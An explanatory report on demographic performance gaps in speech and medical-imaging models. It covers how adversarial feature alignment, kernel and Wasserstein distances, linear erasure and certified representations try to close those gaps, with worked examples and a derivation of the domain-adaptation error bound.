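# Aligning feature distributions across demographic groups to reduce gaps in model performance

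## What is a performance gap between groups, and how is it measured?

Machine-learning models often work better for some groups of people than for others, and a performance gap is the size of that difference. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) compares nine speech recognisers on about 26,000 recordings of US speakers. It scores each system by its word error rate, which is the number of words the system gets wrong, drops or adds, as a share of the words spoken. The most accurate system, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had an error rate of 4.7% overall, 2.8% for white speakers and 8.5% for Black speakers. Black speakers had the highest error rate on all nine systems. Everyone read from the same set of sentences, so the gap must come from the sound of the recordings or from the models, rather than from differences in vocabulary.

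Newer and larger models do not reliably close such gaps. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 speech recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of accented English. In each set they compared a standard accent with whichever accent the systems recognised worst. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it shrank significantly with later release dates on only two of the sets.

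Medical models show the same pattern. CheXzero, a model that reads chest X-rays, matched or beat radiologists at detecting three conditions. But when Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested it on a Spanish data set in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, its rate of missed findings differed between women and men by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings.

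Researchers have developed training methods meant to close these gaps. "The gap" can mean several quantities, and a method can improve one while making another worse, so judging whether a method works requires separate terms for them.

### The parts of a model

A model takes an input X, such as a recording or an X-ray, and predicts a label Y, such as whether the patient has a disease. Its prediction is written Ŷ. A group is a set of people who share the same value of a recorded attribute A, such as sex, age band or skin type. The model's accuracy can differ between groups even if it does not receive A as an input.

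Neural networks usually predict in two steps. An encoder first turns the input into a list of numbers called the representation, Z. For a chest X-ray, some of these numbers might track the width of the heart's shadow. A smaller predictor then computes the label from Z.

The representation can also contain demographic information that the model wasn't trained to predict. Yang and colleagues fitted a simple linear classifier to predict patients' demographics from the internal features that CheXzero computed for 480 X-rays, without changing CheXzero. They measured the classifier's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was 0.92 for female patients and 0.78 for Black patients, while three radiologists looking at the same images predicted race only marginally better than guessing. A predictor that takes Z as input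 therefore has access to information about group membership, whether or not it uses it.

Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the prediction is on one example. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), makes the average loss over all training examples as small as possible, without regard to groups. A group's base rate, which also matters throughout this report, is the share of its members whose true label is positive, for example the share who have the disease.

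### Four measures on one table

In this invented example, a screening programme tests 100 older and 100 younger people for a disease. Fifty of the older people and 20 of the younger people are ill, so the base rates are 50% and 20%. A model "flags" a person when it predicts illness. The table shows three possible models. Because each group has 100 members, the number of errors in a group equals its error rate in percent.

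| Model | Group | Ill people flagged | Healthy people flagged | Total flagged | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Older | 47 of 50 (94%) | 3 of 50 (6%) | 50 | 6 |
| Ordinary | Younger | 12 of 20 (60%) | 12 of 80 (15%) | 24 | 20 |
| Parity | Older | 28 of 50 (56%) | 0 of 50 (0%) | 28 | 22 |
| Parity | Younger | 12 of 20 (60%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 28 | 24 |
| Odds | Older | 40 of 50 (80%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 45 | 15 |
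| Odds | Younger | 16 of 20 (80%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 24 | 12 |

The **error gap** is the difference in error rate between two groups, or between the groups with the lowest and highest error rates if there are more than two. For the ordinary model, it is 20 − 6 = 14 percentage points. **Worst-group performance** is the model's score on the group for which it performs worst. That group can differ between models. It is the younger group under the ordinary model, with a 20% error rate, and the older group under the odds model, with 15%.

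**Demographic parity** holds when every group receives positive predictions at the same rate, or P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). The parity model satisfies it by flagging 28 people in each group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises two objections, both of which follow from the definition's omission of the true label. First, a decision-maker can satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the rates match, and this can happen naturally when there is little training data for one group. In the table, all 28 flagged older people are ill, but 16 of the 28 flagged younger people are healthy. Second, demographic parity rules out a perfect model whenever base rates differ. Here, a perfect model would violate parity because it would flag 50 older people and 20 younger ones.

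Hardt and colleagues proposed **equalised odds** instead. It requires the true positive rate (the share of ill people the model flags) and the false positive rate (the share of healthy people it flags) to match across groups. Formally, Ŷ must be independent of A given Y. A perfect model always satisfies this. The odds model does too, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups, but it fails demographic parity because it flags 45 older people and 24 younger ones.

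Equalised odds does not guarantee equal overall error rates either when base rates differ. The odds model misclassifies 20% of ill people and 10% of healthy people in both groups, but it makes 15 errors among older people and 12 among younger people because the older group contains more ill people.

Replacing the ordinary model with the parity model cuts the error gap from 14 points to 2, but younger people don't benefit. Among them, the parity model finds the same 12 of the 20 who are ill and raises four more false alarms. The gap narrows because the model misses 22 ill older people, up from 3. Narrowing a gap this way is usually called levelling down.

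*MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022), a benchmark of fairness methods for medical images, distinguishes group fairness, which is equal performance across groups, from max-min fairness, which is the best possible performance for the worst-served group. In this example, the parity model is the fairest of the three by the first standard because it has the smallest error gap, but it ranks last by the second, below even the ordinary model.

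### The same disagreements in real data

Ginjala and colleagues measured fairness mainly by dividing the error rate of the worst-served ethnic group by that of the best-served. By that measure, the fairest of their nine systems was Wav2Vec2-large, the oldest design in the test, with a ratio of 1.58. Its error rate for Black speakers was 41.6%, and they call this result "low-accuracy parity". Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had a ratio of 3.03, but its error rate for Black speakers was 8.5%, the lowest of any system. Subtracting the error rates instead makes Qwen3 the fairer of the two, with a gap of about 6 points compared with about 15 for Wav2Vec2. A small difference can produce a large ratio when the best-served group's error rate is close to zero, so they recommend publishing each group's error rate next to any summary of the gap.

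They also blanked out 30% of the audio, and the ratio between ethnic groups fell for all nine systems. The ratio alone would have suggested that fairness improved, even though Qwen3's overall error rate rose from 4.7% to 33.9%.

The measured gap also depends on which groups are compared. Whisper-large-v3, OpenAI's speech recogniser, had an error rate of 10.2% for Black speakers, 9.4% for white speakers and 3.3% for Asian speakers. The difference between Black and white speakers is small enough to be due to chance, but the highest error rate is about three times the lowest.

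Most diagnostic models output a score, and a hospital flags every patient whose score exceeds some threshold. A model can rank ill patients above healthy ones equally often in two groups and still produce different error rates, because all the scores in one group are slightly higher. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, looked for this in 117 chest X-ray models. In one hospital's data, the race groups with the highest and lowest false positive rates differed by a median of 12 false alarms per 100 images without the finding. This difference was statistically significant in 107 of the models, but ranking accuracy, measured by AUC within each group, did not differ significantly in any.

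That does not prove the ranking was equal, because the tests could typically detect only AUC differences above about 0.082, and the median difference between race groups was 0.060. The distinction still matters in practice because a hospital may be able to change a gap in false alarms by moving a group's threshold, without retraining, whereas closing a gap in ranking requires a better model.

Lotfinia and colleagues also show that small gaps can arise by chance. The best and worst groups in a finite sample always differ somewhat, even if the model treats everyone identically. For the false alarm rates in that hospital, chance alone would have produced a median gap of about 4 per 100.

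### Why ordinary training leaves gaps

The most direct cause of a gap is that a small group contributes little to the overall error. If a minority makes up a share α of the data, the overall error is (1 − α) times the majority's error plus α times the minority's. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, point out that this sum can stay small while the minority's error is large. Suppose younger people were 5% of the screening programme and the ordinary model kept its error rates of 6% for older people and 20% for younger people. The overall error would be 6.7%. Halving the error for younger people would lower it by half a percentage point, but so would cutting the error for older people by about half a point. Ordinary training minimises overall error, so it doesn't favour the first improvement over the second. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018),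 in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, add that the problem can worsen over time because people whom a product serves badly stop using it, which shrinks their share of the next round of training data.

Size is only part of the explanation. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's expected error into three terms:

error = noise + bias + variance

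Variance is the error that comes from learning from one limited sample, and it tends to be larger for groups with few examples. Bias arises when the type of model suits one group better than another, as when a straight line fits one group's data well and the other's badly. Noise is the error that even the best possible model makes, and it is larger for a group whose outcomes are harder to predict from the inputs. The gap between two groups is the absolute value of the sum of their differences in variance, bias and noise. More data can reduce variance and a more flexible model can reduce bias, but only measuring something new about people can reduce noise.

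That analysis assumes the labels are correct, but they may not be. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that uses a language model to extract disease labels from radiologists' reports, with less accurate labels for reports in some languages. A model that fits such data perfectly will reproduce the errors. Jones and Glocker tested the effect by relabelling 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy before training. Accuracy for that group fell most where the images made group membership easy to detect, because the model could learn a separate, wrong rule for the mislabelled group. Where membership was hard to detect, they found no significant loss, and the other group's correct labels mostly compensated for the wrong ones.

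### From two cameras to two groups

The two main remedies are alignment and distributionally robust optimisation. Alignment trains the encoder so that the representation it passes to the predictor has the same distribution in every group. Distributionally robust optimisation directly minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss.

Adversarial alignment came to fairness from domain adaptation, where engineers have labelled data from one source, or domain, and want a model that works on another domain for which they have only unlabelled inputs. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) used pictures of everyday objects from Amazon's website, a digital SLR camera and a webcam. They used a technique called gradient reversal to train the encoder to produce features that identify the object without revealing which domain the picture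 came from. For a model with labels only for the Amazon pictures, this raised accuracy on the webcam pictures from 64.2% to 73.0%. It did not help a model trained on handwritten digits recognise photographed house numbers any better.

Later that year, Edwards and Storkey (2015) adopted the idea in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*. They remarked that the values of a sensitive attribute "can be thought of as different domains", and used gender and race as the domains where Ganin and colleagues had used cameras. Their two tasks were to predict income from census records while hiding gender, and to predict whether a diabetes patient would return to hospital while hiding race.

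The substitution changed the goal as well as the data. Domain adaptation aims for higher accuracy on the unlabeled domain. Edwards and Storkey had labels for everybody, and they defined a fair decision as one that satisfies demographic parity. They scored each model by its overall accuracy, minus a penalty for any difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions. That score does not include the error rate of the worst-served group.

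## How does adversarial training hide group membership?

Adversarial alignment adds a small network, the adversary, to the encoder and the predictor. The adversary predicts the group A from the representation Z. Training adjusts the adversary's weights to make these predictions more accurate and the encoder's weights to make them less accurate. It also adjusts the encoder's weights to keep the label predictable from Z, so that Z doesn't lose all useful information. If training works, Z still contains what the predictor needs to detect a disease, for example, but no longer reveals whether the patient is a man or a woman. Engineers then discard the adversary, and the finished model doesn't need anyone's group as an input.

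### One training step

The gradient of a loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight increases. An ordinary update moves each weight a small distance against its gradient, which lowers the loss. Ganin and colleagues changed one detail of this procedure, so that a training step on a batch of chest X-rays goes as follows.

1. The encoder turns each X-ray into a representation Z.
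2. The predictor computes the probability of disease from Z, which gives the label loss, L_Y.
3. The adversary computes the probability of each group from the same Z, which gives the adversary loss, L_A.
4. The software works backwards through the network to find the gradients. The predictor's weights move to lower L_Y, and the adversary's weights move to lower L_A.
5. Between the adversary and the encoder sits a gradient reversal layer. It passes Z forward unchanged, but it flips the sign of the gradient that comes back from the adversary. The encoder's weights therefore move to lower L_Y and to raise L_A.

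In one line, training looks for a balance point of

min over encoder and predictor, max over adversary: L_Y − λ L_A

where λ is the reversal strength, which sets how much hiding the group counts relative to predicting the label. The adversary maximises this expression by making L_A small. The encoder minimises it by making L_Y small and L_A large.

Take a single encoder weight whose label gradient is 0.30 and whose adversary gradient is −0.50, with λ = 0.2. The combined gradient is

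0.30 − 0.2 × (−0.50) = 0.40

With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight falls by 0.04. The label loss falls by about 0.30 × 0.04 = 0.012, and the adversary's loss rises by about 0.50 × 0.04 = 0.020, so the change both improves the label prediction and helps hide the group. The two aims can also conflict. If the label gradient were −0.05, the combined gradient would be −0.05 + 0.10 = 0.05, and the weight would still fall, even though raising it would have improved the label prediction. Without the sign flip, the encoder would add the two gradients and learn features that make the groups easier to tell apart.

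No real function passes its input through unchanged and also has a slope of −1, so Ganin and colleagues call the reversal layer a "pseudo-function". The layer lets ordinary training software run the whole min-max game in a single backward pass. Ganin and colleagues scale the whole adversary loss by λ, so with plain gradient descent and λ = 0.2, the adversary also learns at a fifth of its normal speed. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), an earlier paper by Ganin and Lempitsky, λ is instead inside the reversal layer and scales only the reversed gradient that reaches the encoder.

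Gradient reversal always updates the adversary's own weights to predict the group correctly, so the rest of the network can raise the adversary's loss only by changing what Z contains. Raff and Sylvester (2018), in *Gradient Reversal Against Discrimination*, explain why training the whole network, adversary included, to get the group wrong would fail. The network could identify the group accurately in its early layers and then swap the answer in the last one, which would make the output wrong every time but leave the group plainly visible in Z.

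### What the adversary's loss measures

The adversary's loss is a useful training signal because, for a perfect adversary, it measures how different the groups' representations are. The result comes from *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014), in which one network was trained to produce images and another to tell them from real ones.

Suppose the two groups are the same size, and write p₀(z) and p₁(z) for the distributions of Z in each. For a person with representation z, the best possible adversary gives group 1 the probability p₁(z) / (p₀(z) + p₁(z)). Its average cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicted probabilities, is

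L_A = −½ E₀[ln(p₀ / (p₀ + p₁))] − ½ E₁[ln(p₁ / (p₀ + p₁))]

where E₀ and E₁ are averages over each group. Let m = (p₀ + p₁)/2 be the mixture of the two distributions. Then p₀/(p₀ + p₁) is half of p₀/m, and taking the half out of each logarithm leaves

L_A = ln 2 − ½ [KL(p₀ ‖ m) + KL(p₁ ‖ m)] = ln 2 − JS(p₀, p₁)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of the log ratio between two distributions. The average of the two KL terms is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, JS. Goodfellow and colleagues state the result as −log 4 + 2 JS, and halving that and changing its sign gives the form used here, ln 2 − JS. JS is 0 when the distributions are identical and ln 2, about 0.693, when they don't overlap at all. An encoder that raises the best adversary's loss therefore pulls the two distributions together, and the loss reaches ln 2 only when they match exactly.

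Suppose, for example, that Z is a single feature, either high or low, and is high for 80% of older people and 20% of younger people. The best adversary has a loss of 0.500, so JS is 0.193. Training then changes the shares to 60% and 40%. The adversary's loss rises to 0.673, 97% of its maximum, and JS falls to 0.020. Group membership looks almost hidden, but a predictor that flags everyone with a high value would still flag 60% of older people and 40% of younger people.

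*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) therefore scores the adversary in a way that relates directly to such gaps. It averages the adversary's accuracy over the two groups and rescales the result so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. The paper proves that no predictor that uses Z can have a demographic parity gap larger than the best adversary's score. The proof turns a predictor into an adversary by treating its decisions as guesses about group membership. The odds model from the earlier screening example flags 45 of 100 older people and 24 of 100 younger people. An adversary that answers "older" for everyone flagged and "younger" for everyone else would be right about 45 older and 76 younger people, or 60.5% of the total. Its rescaled score is 2 × 0.605 − 1 = 0.21, which equals the gap between the two flag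 rates. The best adversary does at least as well, so its score is at least 0.21.

Their score also handles groups of unequal size better. If younger people are 5% of the data, an adversary that always gives "older" a probability of 95% is right 95% of the time and has a cross-entropy of only 0.199, without using Z. Averaging within each group first removes this advantage.

The theorem doesn't directly limit differences in error. Madras and colleagues prove a corresponding result for equalised odds, using an adversary that also receives the true label. Giving the adversary this label is a form of conditional alignment.

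Both guarantees need the best possible adversary, but real training uses whichever adversary the network has learned so far. A weaker adversary has a higher loss, which makes the groups look more alike than they are. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) describes this as minimising only a lower bound on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that their procedure converges if the adversary reaches its optimum at every step and training can adjust the distribution directly. Neither condition holds for an encoder trained by gradient descent.

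### How the method developed

Researchers tried to learn representations that hide group membership before they used adversarial training to do it. In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel and colleagues (2013) replaced each person's record with a set of probabilities of belonging to different clusters. They chose the clusters so that cluster membership would help predict the outcome without revealing the group. An organisation could then share the representation with others, who could train their own predictors on it.

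Edwards and Storkey kept that goal but replaced the clusters with a neural encoder and an adversary. On both the income and hospital tasks, this gave a better trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity than the clusters did across most of the range they tested. They updated the adversary on one batch and the rest of the network on the next, instead of using a reversal layer.

Edwards and Storkey also described two practical problems. If the adversary is too accurate, the encoder receives very weak gradients, and if it is too inaccurate, the gradients are uninformative. They tried pausing the adversary when its accuracy passed 90% and pausing the encoder when the adversary's accuracy fell below 60%, which sometimes helped. The second problem is that an encoder can make any adversary fail by producing the same Z for everybody. The label loss should prevent this, as should an optional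 loss for reconstructing the input from Z. But if λ is large, the encoder can still end up producing a constant Z.

Something like this may have happened to Raff and Sylvester, who applied gradient reversal to protected attributes. They set λ to 100 and found that any value from 50 to 2,000 worked equally well. On the census income data, their model had an accuracy of 75.4%, a demographic parity gap of 0.0000, and a score of 1.0000 for consistency, which measures how closely each person's prediction matches those of similar people. A model that gave everybody the same answer would get these scores, since roughly three quarters of the people in that data earn less than the $50,000 threshold. Raff and Sylvester note that their method was 5 points more accurate than the same network without gradient reversal, but that network's accuracy was 70.2%, which is worse than a constant answer. Edwards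 and Storkey had reported 82.5% accuracy and a gap of 0.1 points for their adversarial model on the same task, although Raff and Sylvester could not replicate this result.

Their test with two attributes is more informative. They used hospital records that included race and gender, and measured the gap in average predicted scores for each.

| Groups hidden | Accuracy | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
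|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Race only | 58.4% | 0.2 | 7.1 |
| Gender only | 59.4% | 7.9 | 0.5 |
| Both | 59.8% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Hiding one attribute, race or gender, widened the gap for the other. Raff and Sylvester suggest that a model that loses one source of information relies more on others, including attributes the adversary was not trained to hide. In a second version of their model, hiding only gender also widened the gap for race, but hiding only race did not widen the gap for gender.

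Madras and colleagues addressed a different use, in which one company prepares a representation and sells it to others. Some buyers might care only about accuracy, and some might discriminate on purpose. A strong adversary represents the buyer who discriminates. If even that buyer can't separate the groups using Z, a buyer who ignores fairness can't do so by accident. Madras and colleagues therefore give their adversary Z, while Zhang and colleagues (2018) give theirs only the model's final predictions. Z contains more information than the predictions, so the adversary's score applies to any predictor later trained on Z.

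### Alignment without an adversary

Training two networks against each other is often unstable, so researchers have also used distances that they can compute more directly.

**Kernel distance.** The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares people in pairs, using a kernel k that gives similar representations a high score and dissimilar ones a low score:

MMD² = E[k(z₀, z₀′)] + E[k(z₁, z₁′)] − 2 E[k(z₀, z₁)]

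The first two terms are the average similarity within each group, and the last is the average similarity between the groups. If people resemble members of the other group as much as members of their own, the terms cancel. For suitable kernels, such as the bell-shaped Gaussian kernel, the distance is zero only when the distributions are identical. Louizos and colleagues (2015) added this distance to the training loss in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, which appeared at about the same time as Edwards and Storkey's work. This method needs no second network, but it does require choosing a kernel. If the kernel is very narrow, nearly every pair has a similarity close to zero, and the encoder can learn little from the distance. Edwards and Storkey wrote that it was not yet clear when to prefer MMD to an adversary.

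The **Wasserstein distance** is the smallest average distance that one group's points would have to move to match the other group's distribution. Unlike the Jensen–Shannon divergence, it still gives a direction for improvement when the groups don't overlap. If one group's feature is always 0 and training moves the other's from always 5 to always 1, the Wasserstein distance falls from 5 to 1, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at ln 2.

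*Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (Leteno, Perrot and colleagues, 2025) uses a related measure of how strongly two variables depend on each other, the Wasserstein distance between their joint distribution and the one they would have if they were independent. The paper proves that when the variables are the prediction Ŷ and the group A, this distance is proportional to a weighted sum of demographic parity gaps. For the odds model, the simplest version of the formula gives 0.21, the same as the difference between the model's flag rates.

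Training minimises a slightly different quantity from the one in that proof. Ŷ is hard to train through, so the method uses the internal features of the label predictor instead. It also replaces A with the internal features of a second network that predicts the group. That second network can learn from a different data set, so the method can run where nobody has recorded people's groups, but the result then depends on how well the second network's predictions carry over between the data sets.

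**Linear erasure.** Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) edit a finished representation with a formula, without retraining the encoder. A linear classifier trained to predict group membership from Z with a standard loss, such as cross-entropy, can do no better than ignoring Z if and only if every group has the same mean representation. Their method, *LEACE*, therefore makes the group means equal. It rescales Z so that its features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, removes the directions in which the groups' means differ (just one direction if there are two groups), and undoes the rescaling. Of all linear edits that make the means equal, LEACE changes the representation least, measured by average squared distance.

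Such an edit can also remove information about the label when the label and the group are correlated. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) adapts the approach so that the edit still equalises the groups' means but leaves the covariance between the representation and the label unchanged.

Equal means are a much weaker condition than equal distributions. Suppose a feature is always −1 or +1 in one group and always −3 or +3 in another, with each value equally common. Both means are zero, so the groups pass the LEACE condition, but the feature's absolute value identifies the group every time. Even a linear score can treat the groups differently, since flagging everyone whose feature exceeds 2 would flag half of the second group and nobody in the first. LEACE guarantees that the groups have equal average linear scores, but not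 that equal shares of each group score above a threshold.

### Is the group really hidden?

When an adversary fails to tell the groups apart, the groups may have become indistinguishable, or that particular adversary may have stopped detecting a difference that is still there. Freezing the encoder and training a new classifier to predict group membership from its output tests which is the case.

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) used gradient reversal to hide the race, gender or age of tweet writers. The models predicted either whether a tweet had originally contained a positive or a negative emoji, or whether it mentioned another user. The race labels came from an earlier project that inferred race from writers' locations and vocabulary, so they closely follow dialect. Every data set contained equal numbers from each group, so guessing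 a writer's group would be right 50% of the time.

The adversary's accuracy during training overstated how well the encoder hid group membership. It stayed around 50%, and at one point was 49.0% for race on the emoji task, but a new classifier with the same design reached 56.0% when trained and tested on the same tweets. The new classifier reached 59.7% on 166,000 tweets that were not used in the adversarial training. The table shows its accuracy with and without adversarial training of the encoder.

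| Task | Hidden attribute | Ordinary encoder | Adversarial encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed a good part of the information about race but little of the information about gender or age. The 63.1% accuracy in predicting race equals a score of 0.26 under the rescaling that Madras and colleagues use. This means that a predictor built on the representation Z could flag Black and white authors at rates 26 points apart, though one trained to detect mentions might use little of the remaining information about race.

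Elazar and Goldberg then strengthened the adversary. They made its hidden layer up to 27 times wider, raised λ, and trained several adversaries at once. On the emoji task, five adversaries together reduced the new classifier's accuracy at predicting race to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn the task at all. No setting worked best in every case, and none removed the information completely. They also tried data in which race and emoji were correlated, as groups and labels often are in practice. On this data, one ordinary adversary reduced the new classifier's accuracy from 73.5% to 60.6%, and most of the stronger versions reduced it less.

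In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), including Elazar, questioned part of this result by testing the gender and age classifiers on text from other sources. After adversarial training, the age classifier was right for 53.5% of tweets by new authors in the same collection and 55.1% of blogs, but only about 50% of hotel reviews and social media posts. The gender classifier also stayed close to 50% on most of the new samples. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the classifiers had mostly learned patterns specific to one collection of tweets, which would not bias decisions about other people.

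That finding weakens the evidence about gender and age, but it isn't evidence that the adversary worked, because classifiers trained on the ordinary encoder also failed on new samples. Without any adversary, accuracy for age fell from 67.9% on the original collection to between 50% and 51% on blogs, reviews and social media. There may have been little general information about age to remove. Barrett and colleagues didn't retest race, where the evidence of leakage was strongest. Their work does set a higher standard for such tests, which should evaluate a new classifier on new people and preferably on data from a new source.

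### Wang and colleagues' test with images

Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, measured how much an adversary hides group membership and how much accuracy the model loses as a result. To control the bias exactly, they took 50,000 small pictures in ten classes, such as cats and trucks, and turned some of them grey. In five classes, 95% of the training pictures were in colour, and in the other five, 95% were grey. Whether a picture was in colour or grey stood in for group membership. Each test picture appeared once in colour and once in grey, so a model that had learned to associate colour with certain classes would lose accuracy.

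Ordinary training classified 88.5% of the test pictures correctly. The bias reduced accuracy, because a model trained only on grey pictures got 93.0% of the colour test pictures right, compared with 89.0% for the ordinary model. Two forms of adversarial training were less accurate than ordinary training, at 83.8% and 84.1%.

To check whether their adversarial training had worked, Wang and colleagues trained new linear classifiers to tell colour pictures from grey ones using the learned features. Accuracy was 99.0% before adversarial training and 78.2% after it, still far above the 50% expected from guessing, although they present the drop as a sign that the training was effective. An accuracy of 78.2% is 0.56 on the rescaled measure, so a predictor could still treat colour and grey pictures very differently. Plots of the features showed that colour and grey pictures had moved closer together,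 but so had the ten classes, and the boundaries between the classes had blurred.

A further experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests why. They trained a model only on colour pictures, so it had no bias to learn, and then fitted a linear classifier to its features. The classifier told colour from grey with 82% accuracy. Features useful for recognising objects apparently also carry information about colour, so an encoder that removes the colour information also loses some information that helps with recognition. They give the example of a bank that wants to ignore a loan applicant's gender. A job history that lists "nurse" suggests the applicant is a woman, but the bank can't delete it without losing information it needs to judge the loan.

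Their own method keeps the group information and uses it. The model has one shared encoder and two separate predictors, or heads, one trained only on colour pictures and the other only on grey ones. Each head's training pictures are all colour or all grey, so it can't use colour as a shortcut to the class. At test time, the model adds the two heads' scores for each class, whatever the picture's colour. This classified 92.0% of pictures correctly, the best result in the comparison. Using only the head that matched the picture gave 88.9%, because that head was trained on few examples of half the classes.

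Adversarial training, ordinary training and separate heads kept the same ranking on photographs of faces. The task was to recognise 34 attributes, such as smiling, many of which are more common in pictures of one gender. Wang and colleagues weighted the test so that men and women counted equally for each attribute. They also measured bias amplification, which is positive when the model exaggerates the link between gender and an attribute.

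| Method | Average precision | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.7% | 0.010 |
| Adversarial | 71.9% | 0.019 |
| Separate heads | 76.3% | −0.035 |
| Oversampling | 77.6% | −0.061 |

Adversarial training was the least accurate and most biased method, even after an extensive search for good settings. The best method was oversampling, which shows the model rare combinations of gender and attribute more often. Oversampling had helped only slightly with the colour and grey pictures, where it reached 89.1%, and it did worse than ordinary training when the two domains came from different image collections. Wang and colleagues explain that a model can memorise the same few examples if it sees them repeatedly.

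These experiments are a hard test for alignment because the group and the label are strongly correlated in training, so removing information about one tends to remove information about the other. In the tweets, where Elazar and Goldberg had balanced group and label, adversarial training lowered accuracy by less than 3 points on every task. In both studies, adversarial training did not remove all information about the group.

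### What certificates guarantee

A new classifier that predicts group membership from Z proves that Z still contains group information, but a failed attempt proves little because a better classifier might succeed. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) warns of the same problem during training, where a weak adversary may miss group information that remains in Z.

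Gradient reversal is still used without such a guarantee. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, apply it to a hate speech detector. They want the words that drive the model's decisions to match the words people marked as hateful equally well, whichever group a post targets. They can't train directly on the gap between groups in how well the words match, so they hide the targeted group and expect the gap to shrink. It shrank as they raised λ, with a modest loss of accuracy, but they note that the method doesn't formally guarantee this. Measuring the gap itself, as they do, is safer than inferring it from the adversary's loss.

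Certified methods give up some flexibility in order to cover every possible classifier. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2023) restrict the encoder in *FARE* so that Z can take only a limited number of values. Their encoder is a decision tree, which sorts people into cells by asking a series of questions about them, and everyone in a cell gets the same representation. A predictor can then do nothing except choose which cells to flag. Its demographic parity gap can't exceed

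½ × Σ |share of group 0 in the cell − share of group 1 in the cell|

summed over all cells. These shares are simple proportions, so a sample of people who were not in the training data gives reliable limits on them.

The earlier feature that was high for 60% of older people and 40% of younger people has two cells, and the formula gives a largest possible gap of 20 points. If those shares came from samples of 1,000 people per group, ordinary confidence intervals would put the true gap at no more than about 27 points, with 95% confidence. That limit holds for any predictor. An adversary's loss can't provide such a limit, because Z in a normal neural network can take infinitely many values and no sample covers them all.

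The restriction makes the method better suited to tables of records than to X-rays or speech, where a tree would have to split the data on single pixels or moments of sound. The certificate also applies only to people drawn from the same population as the sample. It limits how differently a predictor can flag the two groups, but not how often it is wrong about either group.

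## When does alignment guarantee a smaller error gap?

Madras and colleagues could limit the demographic parity gap without using true labels. Other researchers do the same with the mutual information I(Z; A), which is zero when Z reveals nothing about the group. For two groups of equal size, it equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their representations. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) uses a result by Gupta and colleagues that I(Z; A) limits the parity gap of every predictor built on Z, whatever the task. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) bounds the difference in the parity gap between the training data and new people, using mutual information that doesn't involve labels either.

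Whether a prediction is an error also depends on the label, so any guarantee about the error gap must account for how the label relates to Z in each group.

### The domain-adaptation bound, with groups as domains

The usual theoretical argument for alignment comes from *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010), which analyzes when a model trained on one domain will work on another. For example, a spam filter trained on current users' email may need to work on a new user's email. The same derivation applies when the two domains are replaced with two demographic groups.

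Let H be the set of predictors that training can choose from, such as all linear classifiers on Z. For a predictor h, write err₀(h) and err₁(h) for its error rates in the two groups. For two predictors h and h′, write dis₀(h, h′) and dis₁(h, h′) for the share of each group on which they disagree. The bound uses two quantities:

- D, the distance between the groups, is the largest difference between dis₀(h, h′) and dis₁(h, h′) for any pair of predictors in H.
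- J, the joint error, is the lowest value of err₀(h) + err₁(h) that any single predictor in H can reach. Call that predictor h*.

The derivation takes three steps.

1. When h is wrong about someone in group 1, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So err₁(h) ≤ err₁(h*) + dis₁(h, h*).
2. By the definition of D, dis₁(h, h*) ≤ dis₀(h, h*) + D.
3. When h and h* disagree about someone in group 0, one of them is wrong. So dis₀(h, h*) ≤ err₀(h) + err₀(h*).

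Putting these together gives err₁(h) ≤ err₀(h) + D + J. The same argument with the groups swapped gives the other direction, so

|err₀(h) − err₁(h)| ≤ D + J

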